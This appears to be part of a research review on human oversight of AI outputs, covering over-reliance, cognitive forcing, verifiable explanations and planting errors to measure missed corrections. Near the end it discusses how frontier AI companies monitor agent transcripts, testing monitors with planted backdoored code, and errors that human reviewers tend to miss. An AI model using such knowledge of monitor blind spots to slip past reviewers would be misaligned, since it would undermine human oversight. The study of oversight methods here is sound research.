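One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' review used the same design for several tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Ghai and colleagues' finding that explanations misled people who knew little about incomes.

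Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well humans and AI performed together, and they suggest that researchers give them less priority. But they measured overall performance, which an explanation can leave unchanged while lowering both u and c. They also averaged over very different kinds of explanation, in experiments that mostly predate current language models.

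The results support sending people the cases they judge better than the model does, but there is little direct evidence for dividing work this way. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was not significant (g = 0.22). This approach also requires finding out which cases people judge better, which Jain and colleagues' follow-ups show can be hard. The people who can judge such cases will also become scarcer and more expensive as models improve.

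### Asking for a judgment first

"Cognitive forcing" features in an interface make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements in terms of carbohydrates and flavour.

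Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

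With forcing, people correctly answered more than three times as many of the questions the AI got wrong, but the averages imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right, about 67% instead of 72%. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, these effects nearly cancelled out and overall accuracy barely changed.

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered less than half of the performance people lost by using it, and people who worked without AI still did far better. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. Everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation, so the experiment also can't show how much of the harm came from the suggestion and how much from the explanation.

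People found the interface more complex with forcing. Those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who chose an interface by user satisfaction might well choose the wrong one. Forcing helped everyone find the ingredient, but when the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding mental work got significantly better at the whole task, including the replacement.

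*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI plans for writing tasks. Before deciding whether the AI's draft was ready, some of the 214 participants answered questions about the assumptions behind its plan, some answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some answered both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase cognitive load. Asking both kinds may not have helped and may even have done harm. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, though. A question about assumptions could expose a mistaken goal like the one in the flight example.

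Unlike the other forms of forcing, judging first saves the person no time, because they have to do the whole task themselves. It also helps little when they can't do the task, since their first answer is then a guess. When they can, their first answer is a label that the model hasn't influenced. A developer can use that label as an independent vote, send the item to an expert if the label differs from the model's answer, and compare it with the person's final answer to see what the explanation changed.

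*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends recording such judgments and tracking how often they differ from the machine's. Some tools already require them. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system for evaluating documents that shows the AI's assessment only after the reviewer has finished their own, but does not test how this affects reviewers.

### Making wrong answers cheap to check

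Slowing people down doesn't make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

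They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance compared with the suggestion alone in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in small or medium ones. When the AI instead gave the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), people relied on its wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but took much more work to check. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, unlike the bonuses in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Money may have helped more here because checking a maze needs only effort.

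In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong. However, a real system that could mark the point of its mistake would already have detected the error. The explanations were also always accurate about the path, whereas a language model can leave the faulty step out of its argument.

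Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone only if they let the person verify the AI's answer. Of the 29 earlier results they list, they judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five showed this gain. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, the AI's answers and confidence scores had also produced such a gain without explanations. The pattern is striking, but they classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. One of the five is Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where selective deference could also explain some of the gain.

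Fok and Weld's argument also explains why some explanations that seem checkable don't help. A valid path through a maze shows that the maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't show that it has none, because there may be another route. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid path to one doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

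For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important for an explanation to be verifiable than faithful. In a maze, a path drawn after the AI had guessed the exit would still prove that the exit was right. This is reasonable for deciding whether to accept one answer, but corrective feedback may also need to change how the model reaches its answers. For example, marking "Bob" as irrelevant to hockey emails only helps if the classifier used that word. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for finding faults in a model.

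The main limitation of this approach is that many tasks don't allow it. A programmer can run a test and a fact-checker can read a quotation, which may be why evidence without a verdict did no harm in Jain and colleagues' experiment. But nobody can verify a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

### Giving people information they lack

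Even an explanation that is easy to check adds little if it tells people what they already know. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose estimating in advance how much an explanation could help. They do this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the right answer.

Suppose that half of a set of hotel reviews are fake. Someone who knows only that will be right 50% of the time. The ideal decision-maker could reach 80% by reading the reviews, so the most that better use of the text could add is 30 percentage points. Guo and colleagues call this the theoretic value of explanation:

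Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

where R(X) is the ideal decision-maker's expected score with the information X, and R(∅) is the score with no information about the individual case.

If the ideal decision-maker could reach 60% using only people's unaided decisions, those decisions leave 20 points to gain. If adding the explanation would raise this to 70%, the explanation carries 10 points of information that people's decisions don't already reflect. The behavioural value is how much people's accuracy rises when they see the explanation. If it rises from 60% to 63%, the behavioural value is 3 points. The gap between 3 and 10 suggests that people aren't making full use of the explanation, so training or a clearer display might help. If the explanation had added close to zero points of information instead of 10, the developer would do better to choose another explanation.

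Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can only help people use information they already have. The proof doesn't cover evidence from elsewhere, such as search results, which can give a reviewer new information.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews and weren't very good at it alone. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the content of the explanation. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their own decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, and accuracy changed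 by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first and then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack.

They also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must be verifiable. An explanation can help people use other information better even if it reveals nothing directly about the answer. For example, a note that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't show whether any single answer is right, but it may lead an expert to trust their own judgment.

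The method requires cases with known answers and people's decisions on them, so it doesn't directly apply to problems that nobody can yet solve. For text and images, the researchers also have to group similar cases, so the estimates depend on the grouping. The developer can choose the scoring rule, and could count a missed correction as worse than an unnecessary one instead of scoring only accuracy.

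### Planting errors to measure missed corrections

Developers can't calculate c from ordinary reviewed labels, because they don't know which errors people missed. One solution is to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

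Airports do this routinely. Their X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a weapon or bomb to a real bag, and security officers find out immediately whether they spotted it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum rate have to retrain. The images also give officers practice, which helps because people miss a larger share of threats when real ones are rare. The same could happen to reviewers as models improve and make fewer errors.

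AI companies don't appear to have done the same for their own reviewers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50 of them. Researchers have tested some companies' automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that both the monitors and the people miss.

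Planted errors are useful only if they look real. In the airport study, 51 security officers rated a sample of 600 images, and about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common for loose items in trays (65%) than for bags (8%). Officers may learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

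Explanations make it harder to plant realistic errors. If a developer changes a label from right to wrong but keeps the original explanation, the mismatch will reveal the error. The model has to write an argument for the wrong label that is as persuasive as its usual ones. Even then, planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones that matter most, because they are limited to errors people can imagine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when developers train AI agents on flawed human supervision, the errors that remain are especially likely to be ones that human reviewers miss.

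The method also takes a lot of reviewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in c from 60% to 40%, a developer would need about 100 planted errors with the explanation and another 100 without it. If one item in 50 contains a planted error, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 items. The developer then has to remove every planted error before training on the labels.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking real defects instead. For each piece of AI-generated work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and when anyone discovered a defect. This avoids artificial errors and could show whether reviewers miss more defects when AI helps them. But it counts only the defects that somebody finds, so an explanation would look successful if it led everyone to keep missing a defect.
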